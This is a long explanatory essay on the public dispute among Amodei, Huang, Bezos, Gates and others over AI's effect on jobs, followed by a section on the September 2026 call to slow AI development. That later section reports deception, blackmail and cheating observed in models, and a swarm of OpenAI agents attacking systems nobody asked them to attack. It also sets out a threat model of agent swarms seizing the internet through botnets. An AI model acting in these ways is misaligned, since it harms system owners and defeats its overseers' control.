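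Huang said in Paris that some jobs would become obsolete and many would appear, because "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people". He explained his reasoning in July, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*. He argued that people have always found more to do, and that farming became far more productive without everybody running out of work. Amodei would be "absolutely correct", he said, and higher productivity would mean fewer workers, if people had no new ideas and their current work was all that anyone would ever need. Huang predicted that "there will be more jobs" but conceded that some people would lose theirs.

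Huang told CNN that month that productivity gains turn into job losses "if the world runs out of ideas", the version of his argument that other outlets quoted most. As evidence, he said that productivity and employment have risen together over 300 years, including the era of computers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*).

Suppose a company has ten programmers and AI lets each of them do three times as much. If the company wants only as much software as before, it needs three or four of them. If it wants three times as much, it keeps all ten, and if it wants five times as much, it has to hire. Jobs therefore grow only if demand grows faster than productivity, and that requires somebody to pay for the new ideas. In Huang's own example, trucks could drive themselves between cities while the drivers worked short routes and slept at home. That may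 well be a nicer job, but the trucks would cover most of the miles without a driver, so freight would have to grow enormously to keep every driver busy.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, answered Huang in the same Axios article, saying that companies making the technology had an obligation to be open about its effects. He was defending the decision to give the warning and did not address the argument about demand.

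Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had just predicted an exception to Huang's rule. In a June 2025 memo to employees, he wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, and that he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink its corporate workforce over the next few years. Quiroz-Gutierrez set this warning beside Amodei's. Huang's "whenever" was too strong, but he could still be right about the economy and Jassy about Amazon, since other employers might hire the people Amazon no longer needed.

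Sam Altman's view was closer to Huang's. In "The Intelligence Age", an essay from September 2024, he wrote that a lamplighter who could see the modern world would find its prosperity "unimaginable". He expected significant changes in the labour market but did not fear that people would run out of things to do. The lamplighter is an odd example, because electric light eliminated his job. Later generations got the prosperity, whereas Amodei's forecast was about people starting work in the next five years. By June 2025, Altman was writing in "The Gentle Singularity" that whole classes of jobs would go away, but that the world would be growing rich enough to consider new policies in response.

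### The "doomer" label and the "outrageous lie"

Amodei responded to Huang's account of his motives in an episode of the *Big Technology* podcast released on 30 July 2025. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, said that people like Huang thought Amodei believed only he could build AI safely and therefore wanted to control the industry. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei replied, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). When Kantrowitz apologised in case he had got Huang's words wrong, Amodei said that the words were correct and the claim itself was outrageous. The exchange was about who should build AI, so Amodei was not calling Huang's view of the job market a lie.

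Amodei offered Anthropic's conduct as evidence. The company had published a policy tying stronger safety measures to more capable models, encouraged competitors to copy it, and released safety research that they could use. He called this a "race to the top". Nvidia replied by accusing him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

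Amodei also said he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure in about half of cases and, three or four years later, in roughly 95 percent. He said he went into AI because he had come to think biology was too complicated for human researchers alone, and that he understood the harm of delay better than the people on Twitter who cheered for acceleration.

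This is a good reason to believe that Amodei wants the technology to succeed, but a person can want AI to cure diseases and still expect it to put millions out of work. Amodei also called other people doomers. He said the real doomers claimed to know that nobody could build AI safely, and he called their arguments "gobbledygook".

### "The Adolescence of Technology", January 2026

Amodei set out his whole position on 26 January 2026 in an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He asked the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and working far faster than anyone else. He called the AI equivalent a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended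 the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

He then asks what a national security adviser should fear about such a country, and gives five answers. It might have aims of its own and take over. It might follow instructions, including those of terrorists who want to make biological weapons. A government or a company might use it to seize power through mass surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands. Finally, the pace of change might cause harm that is hard to foresee, such as addiction to AI companions.

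Amodei takes a position between two camps on loss of control. Some people think that a trained model can no more turn on humanity than a robot vacuum cleaner can, a view he attributes to Yann LeCun in a footnote. He counters by citing deception, blackmail and cheating that developers have already seen in their models. Others think that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power. He calls this argument vague and full of hidden assumptions, above all that a model consistently pursues one narrow goal. He claims only that developers cannot fully predict what training produces, that some models will behave badly in persistent ways, and that this becomes more dangerous as models grow more capable. He calls this "a real risk with a measurable probability" but gives no figure.

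In January Amodei still thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He preferred to deny advanced chips to authoritarian states so that democracies could use their lead to be careful. This proposal, too, would cost Huang's company money. Amodei returned to the question of stopping or slowing AI in an essay that September.

The economic part of the essay starts by assuming that people have solved all the security problems. Amodei uses farming to explain how machines usually affect work. At first, machines make farmers more productive and wages rise. When machines do 90 percent of the job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, and the number of farmers may even grow. (Economists call a version of this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.) Eventually machines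 do almost everything, farm employment collapses, and people move to factories and later to offices. Amodei accepts that there is no fixed amount of work to share out, though critics often accuse him of ignoring this. He would still bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same path.

One reason is speed. In two years, he writes, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. People cannot retrain at that pace. He adds that speed alone only makes the transition more painful, and that the labour market could recover afterwards.

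Amodei argues that the damage might last because AI is improving at many kinds of work at once. A graduate who cannot find a job in finance would normally try consulting or law, which need similar general abilities, but AI is getting better at all three. It would also be good at many of the new jobs that growth creates. This is his answer to Huang, because the company with ten programmers will hire more only if the extra work still requires programmers alongside AI. If AI can do that work alone, the company could want a hundred times as much software without hiring anyone.

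Amodei gives two more reasons. The first is that AI seems to overtake less able workers before more able ones. People can retrain when a skill becomes obsolete, but not when they lack ability, so he fears an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. The second is that people have usually kept some work because each machine left gaps, but AI companies look for the gaps in their models and train the next model to fill them.

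Amodei also considers several objections. Because companies may adopt AI slowly, he allows up to five years for the effect on jobs, though he expects the technology itself sooner. Physical work may last longer, but he expects AI to speed up robotics. He is less sure about work where people value a human touch. Another objection is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. He replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive than a person, the trouble of dealing with the person could outweigh the gain, and even if it did not, the person's wage might be very low.

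The argument is coherent, but much of its evidence comes from software, and some of it from inside Anthropic, where engineers have strong reasons to use AI and the skill to do so. Code is also unusually easy to check automatically. Amodei had said in the July podcast that progress was faster in mathematics and programming than in more subjective tasks, but called this "very much a temporary obstacle". Law firms and insurance offices may turn out to resemble Anthropic, but in January 2026 that was an extrapolation.

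One of Amodei's remedies is closer to Huang's view. He writes that companies can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or to do more with the same number, and that Anthropic might steer its customers towards the second. He expects the market to produce some of both.

### Huang's "God complex" remark, spring 2026

Huang admitted in January 2026 that some jobs would disappear (Fortune, 2026). By the spring, he was harsher about the people making forecasts. In an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, he said that such predictions came from "people who are like me, CEOs", who "adopt a God complex" and soon think they know everything. Ma (2026) reported the interview on 2 May in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* and noted that Huang named nobody. But the 50 percent figure he then attacked was plainly Amodei's.

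Huang called it "ridiculous" to scare people with claims that AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. His evidence concerned only the claim about jobs. He estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in a few years, and he cited data from the hiring site Indeed that showed rising demand for software engineers.

He also distinguished a job's task from its purpose. A software engineer's task is to write code, but the purpose is to solve problems and find new ones worth solving. If AI takes over the task, he argued, the engineer has more time for the purpose. Companies will want more engineers because the world needs "a trillion lines of code" instead of the current billion a day. Ma compares this to the Jevons paradox, which the economist Torsten Slok had applied to legal and financial services.

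The distinction works best for senior staff. A junior programmer or first-year lawyer spends much of the day on tasks that someone else has defined, and learns the purpose of the job by doing them. A company might therefore hire more engineers overall but fewer graduates, which would fit Huang's view and partly support Amodei's. Huang's figure of half a million new jobs doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't account for jobs lost.

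Huang's practical complaint was that the warnings could do harm. If they persuaded students not to become software engineers and the country then needed more of them, "that's hurtful", he said. This is a fair point even if Amodei were sincere, but it depends on the forecast being wrong. If the profession does shrink, the warning will have helped the students who avoided it.

### Where they contradict each other

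Amodei and Huang sometimes answer claims the other did not make. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) promoted its interview with Huang using his line, "Anybody who is saying that AI is wiping out jobs is scaring people". Amodei had agreed three months earlier that AI was probably not yet doing so. Huang's argument from 300 years of history concerns total employment over the long run, while Amodei's forecast covers new office workers over five years. Total employment can recover even after a generation of young people has had a bad start to their careers. Neither man has denied that AI will create some jobs and destroy others.

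Amodei and Huang contradict each other about the next few years. If unemployment passes 10 percent by 2030, Huang's claim that more productive companies hire more people will have been wrong for those years, even if hiring recovers later. If unemployment stays near 4 percent, Amodei will have been wrong about the size of the job losses, or at least their timing.

Their underlying disagreement is about what AI will be able to do without people. Huang's argument depends on people continuing to supply something AI lacks, so that every new project needs some of them. Amodei expects AI to need less and less from people. According to Axios, both men expect AI that is smarter than humans soon, so Huang has to explain why companies would still need people to supply the purpose. Economic history offers limited guidance, because no earlier machine could do most of the new work it made possible.

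Amodei has since softened his emphasis. In early May 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was "changing the narrative". In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that he is not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and that Anthropic helps customers do more with the staff they have, but that there is still "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei, although Amodei's forecast still had almost four years to run.

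## Bezos's argument that AI will cause a labour shortage

Jensen Huang argued that more productive companies hire more people. Jeff Bezos goes further and predicts that employers will struggle to find enough workers, partly because AI will lower the cost of living so much that many people will choose to work less. He has repeated this prediction since May 2026, but it is a recent addition to his views. In earlier years he also talked about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and he took it more seriously than "dead wrong" might suggest.

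### Bezos on AI from 2017 to 2025

In May 2017 Bezos told the annual gala of the Internet Association, an American trade group, that AI was in "a golden age". GeekWire reported that he called machine learning a "horizontal enabling layer", meaning that it would improve every business, government office and charity. He said Amazon's voice assistant and delivery drones were the showy uses, but much of the value came from better search results, product recommendations and inventory forecasts. Amazon also planned to sell these techniques to organisations that could not hire their own experts.

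A year later he discussed the dangers of AI at a Forum on Leadership, which the Bush Center's *The Big Disrupters* dates to 20 April 2018. Beebom's *Bezos Contradicts Gates, Musk* quotes him as saying that the idea of a "general AI overlord that subjugates us or kills us all" was overhyped. Even if people built a machine that chose its own aims, he thought it "unlikely that such a thing's first instincts would be to exterminate us". But Nick Bostrom's argument does not depend on instincts, so Bezos was rejecting a simpler danger than the one Bostrom had described.

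Bezos did worry about autonomous weapons. He called them "extremely scary" and thought existing, narrow AI was enough to build them. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, he wanted an international treaty modelled on the Geneva Conventions.

At the same forum he said that people who feared mass unemployment were "unimaginative" about future jobs. He said a farmer in 1918 would never have believed in massage therapists or dog psychiatrists. The example shows that new occupations appear, but not that there will be enough of them. CIO Dive noted that Amazon, one of the keenest users of robots, was still hiring and had more than half a million employees. That fits his theory, but a company taking customers from other shops can automate and hire at the same time while total employment in shops falls.

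Bezos gave his fullest answer on AI catastrophe in December 2023, in an interview recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*. He said large language models were "not inventions, they're discoveries". Engineers know exactly how a Boeing 787 will behave because they designed it, he said, whereas the models' makers are "constantly getting surprised by their capabilities". He said even specialised AI could be very bad for humanity if people used it in weapons, and that humans had not been mature enough to handle nuclear weapons. He was still very optimistic, arguing that people have many ways to make themselves extinct and that AI was more likely to save them from these than to destroy them. He thought some people worried too much, but he called it "a valid debate".

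Amodei would agree with much of this, including the part about surprises. The interview also supports reading "dead wrong" as a remark about jobs.

In October 2025, when investors were worried about an AI bubble, Bezos said at Italian Tech Week in Turin that AI was in "a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles". He argued, as he later did with Sorkin, that the good ideas would make up for the bad ones because society keeps the resulting inventions. He gave the example of the 1990s biotechnology boom, which produced life-saving drugs. Fortune added that many of the biotechnology companies went bankrupt or sold themselves for a fraction of their starting value, and that the industry's accumulated losses passed $40 billion.

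The comparison works best for knowledge. A drug's formula is as useful after a crash as before it, and so are methods for training AI, but the chips in a data centre lose much of their value within a few years. The comparison also leaves out the employees of failed companies, who benefit from the new drugs like everyone else but have to find other jobs. Bezos's argument about labour has a similar gap, since he says much more about the eventual state of the economy than about how people will manage the transition.

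### The forecast since May 2026

Bezos first told CNBC on 20 May that AI would cause a labour shortage. On 11 June he returned to the channel with Vik Bajaj, his co-founder at Project Prometheus, and told the presenter David Faber to expect "labor scarcity". He now expected some people to give up overtime and some couples to give up a second job (CNBC, *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak*, 2026). Six days later he told the VivaTech conference in Paris that he "totally" disagreed with the many smart people who thought AI would make humans redundant. Gioino (2026), in *AI is going to create a labor shortage*, observed that Bezos did not address the figures on layoffs.

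In the autumn Bezos told Bret Baier of Fox News that a worker might support a family on a three-day week. "It's going to actually be difficult to hire people," he said. Fore (2026), in *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households*, contrasted this with the 30,000 jobs Amazon had cut.

### From productivity to scarcity

Bezos's argument starts from the claim that AI can raise output per worker. He compares a software engineer to somebody digging out a basement with a shovel who is about to get a bulldozer. He also asked Faber to imagine that, with Prometheus's tools, a thousand people who now need more than ten years to develop a jet engine could do it in five years, or two, or one. Few people in this dispute doubt the claim, and Amodei expects even larger gains.

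Bezos then assumes that people will always want more done. "We humans are never going to run out of problems," he told Sorkin, and in Paris he called the things people want to do "endless". Somebody still has to pay for those things, as with Huang's new ideas. Bajaj told Faber that inventions create jobs and that there would be more work in engineering and manufacturing, even though machines already do much of the factory work.

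Higher productivity should also make things cheaper. Bezos predicts deflation, a fall in prices, for "certain core" goods, naming food and housing construction. Unlike Huang, he also argues that if a family can buy what it needs with less money, one of two earners may stop working, and others may work fewer hours. Employers who want more done than before would then have fewer people willing to do it.

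If a couple earn equal salaries and spend all of their income, one of them can stop working without lowering their standard of living only if prices halve, the remaining salary doubles, or a mix of the two makes up the difference. If food and housing take half their budget and both halve in price, the couple's costs fall by a quarter, which leaves them short by a quarter of their former income.

Housing may not become that cheap either, because AI can lower the cost of building a house but can't create more land. Bezos told Sorkin that rents are high because governments subsidise demand while restricting supply through zoning and permits. He thinks AI could approve or reject a building permit in ten seconds and list the reasons for a refusal. That would save builders months or years, but it wouldn't let them build a block of flats where zoning rules forbid one.

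The history of work partly supports Bezos's theory. Working weeks in rich countries are much shorter than they were in the nineteenth century, as the theory would predict. But Murray-Sterzel cites Pew Research Center figures showing that in 2025 both parents worked full-time in 52 percent of American different-sex couples with children under 18, up from 31 percent in 1975. American output per hour more than doubled in those fifty years, and many families used the opportunity to earn more rather than work less. Women's access to better careers explains much of the change, and Bezos says couples who want two jobs can keep them. Still, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work about fifteen hours a week within a century, and he underestimated how much they would want to buy.

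One-earner households are also ambiguous evidence, because a count of earners doesn't distinguish families in which one partner has happily resigned from those in which one partner cannot find work. Wages would help to distinguish them. In Bezos's future, employers raise wages to tempt people back, while in Amodei's, applicants compete for the remaining jobs and wages stagnate or fall.

Bezos attaches one condition to his forecast, that governments do not "hamstring" AI with regulation "too early". He said this about prices, but it applies to the labour shortage too, because families can give up a salary only if goods become cheaper. He accepts that some regulation is right, though earlier in the interview he warned that too much interference in business could stop the goose from laying golden eggs. He has not said which rules would hamstring AI or when it would no longer be too early for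 them. This makes the forecast hard to refute, because if prices don't fall, he could blame whatever rules governments had passed by then.

Bezos's prediction also lacks a number and a date. In June he expected "very significant change" over roughly ten years, but he was talking about progress in engineering, not the shortage. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. If Bezos has the mid-2030s in mind, large job losses could come first and a shortage later, so both men could claim to have been right.

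### The bulldozer in numbers

Whether the bulldozer helps people who dig basements for a living depends on how many more basements customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written here as *e*. A price cut of 1 percent raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5 percent if *e* is 0.5, 1 percent if *e* is 1, and 1.5 percent if *e* is 1.5.

Suppose each digger now finishes five times as many basements, prices fall to a fifth of their old level, and *e* stays the same. Customers then buy 5^*e* times as many basements, so the number of diggers is multiplied by 5^*e* / 5, which is 5^(*e*−1).

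| Elasticity (*e*) | Basements sold | Diggers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 times as many | 0.45 of the old number |
| 1 | 5 times as many | the same number |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as many | 2.24 times the old number |

Bezos is right about the diggers if *e* is above 1. His remark that problems never run out does not show that it is, because people can have endless wants and still need only one basement each. Cheap digging might make new tunnels and swimming pools affordable, so demand for digging is probably more elastic than demand for basements. Demand for software may be even more elastic, but nobody knows whether it will stay that way once prices have fallen far. Families did not eat five times as much when farming became five times as productive, even though food had once been the largest expense for most of them.

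The elasticity of demand matters more as tools improve. If each digger finished fifty times as many basements, and prices again fell in proportion, employment would drop to 14% of its old level at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise to about seven times that level at 1.5. Optimists and pessimists about jobs can therefore both cite the same advance in AI as evidence.

The calculation also favours Bezos's argument by assuming that customers get the whole saving. If the digging company cut its price only by half and kept the rest as profit, then at an elasticity of 1.5 customers would buy 2.83 times as many basements, and the company would need only 57% of its old workforce to dig them. To keep employment from falling, *e* would have to be above 2.3.

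The case in which diggers lose their jobs is less bleak for the economy as a whole. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the full price cut, customers' total spending on basements falls to 45 percent of what it was, and employment falls by the same proportion. Customers can spend the other 55 percent elsewhere, such as on restaurant meals, and create jobs there, as Andreessen argued. This argument has held up well with earlier machines, but it fails if AI and robots can do the new jobs too, as Amodei fears.

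Total employment could hold up without any labour shortage. A shortage would occur only if people left work faster than demand for them fell, as Bezos's argument requires. At an elasticity of 0.5, a town of 100 diggers would not run short until more than 55 of them had retired or found something better to do. At an elasticity of 1, it would run short if one digger left. Voluntary departures can therefore cause a shortage in a labour market that is already close to balance, but they could not plausibly offset a collapse in demand.

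### Objections to Bezos's forecast

When Bezos finished predicting lower prices, Sorkin asked, "But is there a transition cost?" Bezos replied with his idea about building permits. Sorkin moved on to layoffs, and Bezos never answered the question directly. It matters because a digger who loses a job in 2027 and finds restaurant work only in 2032 still has to pay rent in between.

Bezos denied that AI caused Amazon's layoffs. When Sorkin brought up Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block and attributes its layoffs directly to AI, Bezos said that Sorkin would have to ask Dorsey, and that Amazon was not seeing the same thing. However, Gioino lists Amazon among the companies that have cited AI as a reason for cuts, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. These accounts may refer to different things. A company can dismiss people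 because a model now does their work, or because it wants to spend their salaries on data centres, and Bezos's denial would be true in the second case.

Faber asked how the gains would be distributed. Bezos said that they "can't help but be shared", as the gains from the plough were. He argued that penicillin helps everyone and that the iPhone is not reserved for a few people.

Bezos is right that useful products tend to spread, but a family also needs income, which can disappear even as cheap products get better. The steam engine, another of his examples, made Britain much richer, yet for several decades British wages lagged well behind output. Murray-Sterzel argues that higher productivity pays for shorter hours only if the savings reach employees. If companies keep them as profit, a family may lose its second income without gaining any free time. Bezos's analogy leaves out this problem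 because the man with the shovel is digging a basement for his own house, so he keeps the entire benefit of the bulldozer. Most software engineers are paid a salary to build things for someone else, so the gains from AI may go to their employers.

Some politicians want the state to collect part of the gains from AI. The Washington Examiner reported in June that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund, and quoted Senator Elizabeth Warren, who argued that mass job losses would require money for universal health care. When Sorkin mentioned universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, Bezos suggested that the government should first stop taxing nurses who earn $75,000 a year. He calculated that such a nurse in Queens pays more than $12,000 in tax and that the bottom half of earners supply only 3 percent of the total. The tax cut would help her and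 make it easier for her family to manage on one salary, but it would do nothing for a nurse or an engineer who had lost her job and had no earnings to tax.

Bezos told Baier in his Fox interview that Prometheus's tools would be so easy to use that "anyone will be able to be an engineer". This also poses a difficulty for his argument, because if anyone can do the job, employers have far more people to choose from and a shortage of engineers becomes less likely.

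### Amodei's remedies, June 2026

In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts parts of Bezos's case. He expects AI to produce very fast economic growth by speeding up science, technology and the running of companies. Like Bezos, he complains about slow permits, and he gives the example of medicine, where a new drug usually takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory system. He wants regulators to accept some computer simulations in place of slow experiments. For the uses of AI, as opposed to AI itself, he worries more that regulators will obstruct progress than that they will miss a danger.

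Bezos and Amodei disagree about what growth does for people who live on a salary. Economists have usually assumed that growth is hard to achieve and that redistribution may reduce it. Amodei suspects that AI will reverse the problem by making growth easy and fair distribution hard, leaving the economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Bezos's bulldozer example depends on the usual adjustments still working. In a footnote, Amodei refers readers to his January essay for why those adjustments may be "overwhelmed by the pace of the technology".

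Amodei's proposed remedies depend on how severe the job losses are. He would have governments start by measuring displacement better, using data that companies do not have. They could then offer employers tax incentives to keep staff, pay for training and help people find new jobs faster. He also favours wage insurance, which compensates people who move to a lower-paid job. Somebody who went from $80,000 to $55,000 would get the $25,000 difference, at least for a time, and so would have less reason to hold out for a job like the old one. If AI permanently reduces the need for workers, he would move to basic income or to accounts that give everyone a share of capital, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

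An employer who takes a subsidy to keep staff that AI could replace will lower its prices more slowly, and Bezos is counting on lower prices. Amodei accepts this inefficiency because he expects AI's productivity gains to make up for it. Wage insurance is easier to defend under either forecast. If Bezos is right and employers are raising pay to attract staff, few people will claim it, so it will cost very little.

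Amodei also rejects the common industry complaint that AI merely needs "better marketing". Bezos had told Faber that people were pessimistic because "a bunch of smart people are telling them to be". Amodei thinks people are worried because the risks are real. The evidence on jobs does not yet show which of them is right.

### Gates's essay, August 2026

In May, Sorkin asked Bezos whether this time was different, and Bezos replied, "No, it's not different, it's even better." Bill Gates published a long warning about AI on 26 August. He told The New York Times that the AI era was "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different", in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He agreed that earlier breakthroughs had created more jobs than they destroyed, and admitted that he was making "a hell of a claim".

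Gates (2026), in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, agrees with Amodei that AI differs from farm machinery in its speed and in its ability to do the new jobs too. He expects entry-level and mid-level jobs to suffer most, while most of the new jobs will require skills that take years to learn. He also expects robots to compete with people for some manual jobs in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade.

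Gates starts from the same falling prices as Bezos and reaches the opposite conclusion. Once one company replaces staff with AI and cuts its prices, he argues, its competitors have to do the same or lose their customers, and if established companies hesitate, start-ups will do it instead. Bezos focuses on the families who pay the lower prices, while Gates focuses on the workers whose employers have to match them. Most people are both buyers and workers, so they gain if their pay holds up while prices fall and lose if their pay disappears. The price cuts that Bezos predicts would therefore not alone show that he was right about work.

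Gates argues that the tax system makes this worse. An employer pays payroll taxes on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately. He would tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use of their models, and spend the money on retraining and a stronger safety net. In 2025, Amodei suggested a token tax of about 3 percent. Gates first proposed a robot tax nine years ago. GeekWire reports that he knows it is not economically efficient but thinks a fast-growing economy can tolerate some inefficiency to keep people employed.

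The effect of such a tax on jobs would also depend on the elasticity of demand. The tax would reduce employment in industries where cheaper AI brings companies so many customers that they hire more people, and slow job losses in industries where demand grows only a little. Governments would have trouble telling these industries apart in advance, though Gates wants to spare uses that make health care and education cheaper.

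His most unusual proposal, which he calls "Human Reserved", is to set some jobs aside for people even when machines could do them. He compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but decide not to. His examples include telling a patient about an incurable disease and the care his father received while dying of Alzheimer's. He would also reserve jobs whose holders are unlikely to find other work. This is harder to justify in the same way, because customers may not care whether a person or a machine does them. He admits he does not know who would choose the jobs, how to stop companies from cheating, or what would happen to trade with countries that let robots do the same work.

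Gates wants new national and international institutions to make these decisions, and he ranks that above the tax and the reserved jobs. He estimates that creating them would take years, and he wants governments to start before unemployment rises sharply. Governments risk more by waiting than by preparing. If they prepare and Bezos's shortage arrives, they will have spent money on agencies with too little to do, but if they wait for the shortage and it doesn't come, they will be designing a safety net while people are already losing their jobs.

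Gates and Bezos both expect people to work less. Gates has suggested a two-day week, and he told GeekWire that he had used Anthropic's model Claude to explore ways of reserving up to 40 percent of work for humans and spreading it through shorter days and earlier retirement. In Bezos's version, people whose labour is scarce and well paid choose to work three days a week, whereas Gates would ration the work that machines had left.

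## The call to slow AI development, September to December 2026

In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", but on 12 September he published an essay calling for a slowdown. Several of his competitors agreed within hours, and by the end of the month six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump that did not slow AI development. The argument about jobs continued, but technology leaders were now arguing mainly about loss of control, as they had in 2023.

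Others in the industry had raised the alarm before Amodei that year. The July petition for tools to slow AI had 1,134 signatures by the 28th, including 533 from Anthropic and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. An Anthropic researcher had also warned publicly that AI was spiralling out of control. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, reported fears that American politicians would ignore such a warning as the midterm elections approached.

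### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building its next generation. Amodei feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control their models. The second is the summer's break-in by OpenAI's models, in which a swarm of cooperating agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

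The break-in did little damage, but Amodei was worried about a later swarm with the same faults and greater abilities. He thought that within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a warning about what could happen, so a year without such an attack would not refute it, but it is far more specific than the extinction statement he signed in 2023.

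He also thinks the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers would have had little to study. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to correct. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the danger.

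This explains well why extra time is more useful than it used to be. But "untenable" was a judgement about whether a slowdown could work, and having a better use for the time does not make rivals more willing to slow down, which is a problem his plan has to solve. The plan also asks for less than the pause letter did. "Pacing", as he uses the word, lets companies keep training models if they take enough time to make them safe and outsiders confirm it.

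### Amodei's plan

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, every frontier lab would admit a team of outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as employees. He suggests organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The evaluators would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Without outsiders on site, a lab could promise to slow down and secretly carry on. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and called on governments to require other labs to do the same.

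Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. In a November sequel, Amodei named China as the government he had in mind and said America should keep its export controls on chips in the meantime.

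Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

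He is right about Anthropic's voluntary step. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic can report a broken promise, but cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Karpf also noticed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman did delay OpenAI's, until the company could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was still raising money to compete.

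### How the other executives replied

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella all agreed within hours (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare consensus among the major labs on such an important issue, but added that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

The four men had not all agreed to the same thing. Gonzalez reported that Altman wanted regulation in America and a compact between Washington and Beijing. This fits Altman's earlier view that governments should decide how fast to go. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body for frontier models. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter without expecting anyone to act on it, but this time the heads of two leading labs wanted to slow down. Nadella welcomed pacing but did not want a few firms to control AI. His reservation matters because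 companies that jointly set the pace of AI development could also end up deciding who gets to build it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objected to treating models as persons. Amodei's description of agents "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group" is open to this objection. But a lab can slow down because it fears what a model will do, whether or not anyone thinks the model has feelings or rights.

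Mark Zuckerberg argued that each lab has both a duty and an incentive to make its own models safe. If he is right, the labs don't need an agreement. Jensen Huang, who attended Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco that week, said that no new laws were needed. Two weeks later he gave a reason similar to Zuckerberg's: "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, customers will avoid a company whose models are unsafe, so the company will make them safe without anyone forcing it to.

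### Whether a lab can slow down alone

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about incentives, and a simple game with two equally strong labs shows what the disagreement depends on. Each lab either races or paces, which means developing more slowly and spending the time on safety. The numbers are invented. Each lab earns 100 points if neither gets ahead, and a lab that races while the other paces takes 20 points from it. Each lab would lose 500 points in a disaster, whichever of them caused it, because the public would turn against the whole industry. The chance of a disaster is 1 percent if both pace, 3 percent if one races and 4 percent if both race.

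If both pace, each can expect 100 − 5 = 95 points. If only one races, it can expect 100 + 20 − 15 = 105 points, and the other can expect 100 − 20 − 15 = 65. If both race, each can expect 100 − 20 = 80.

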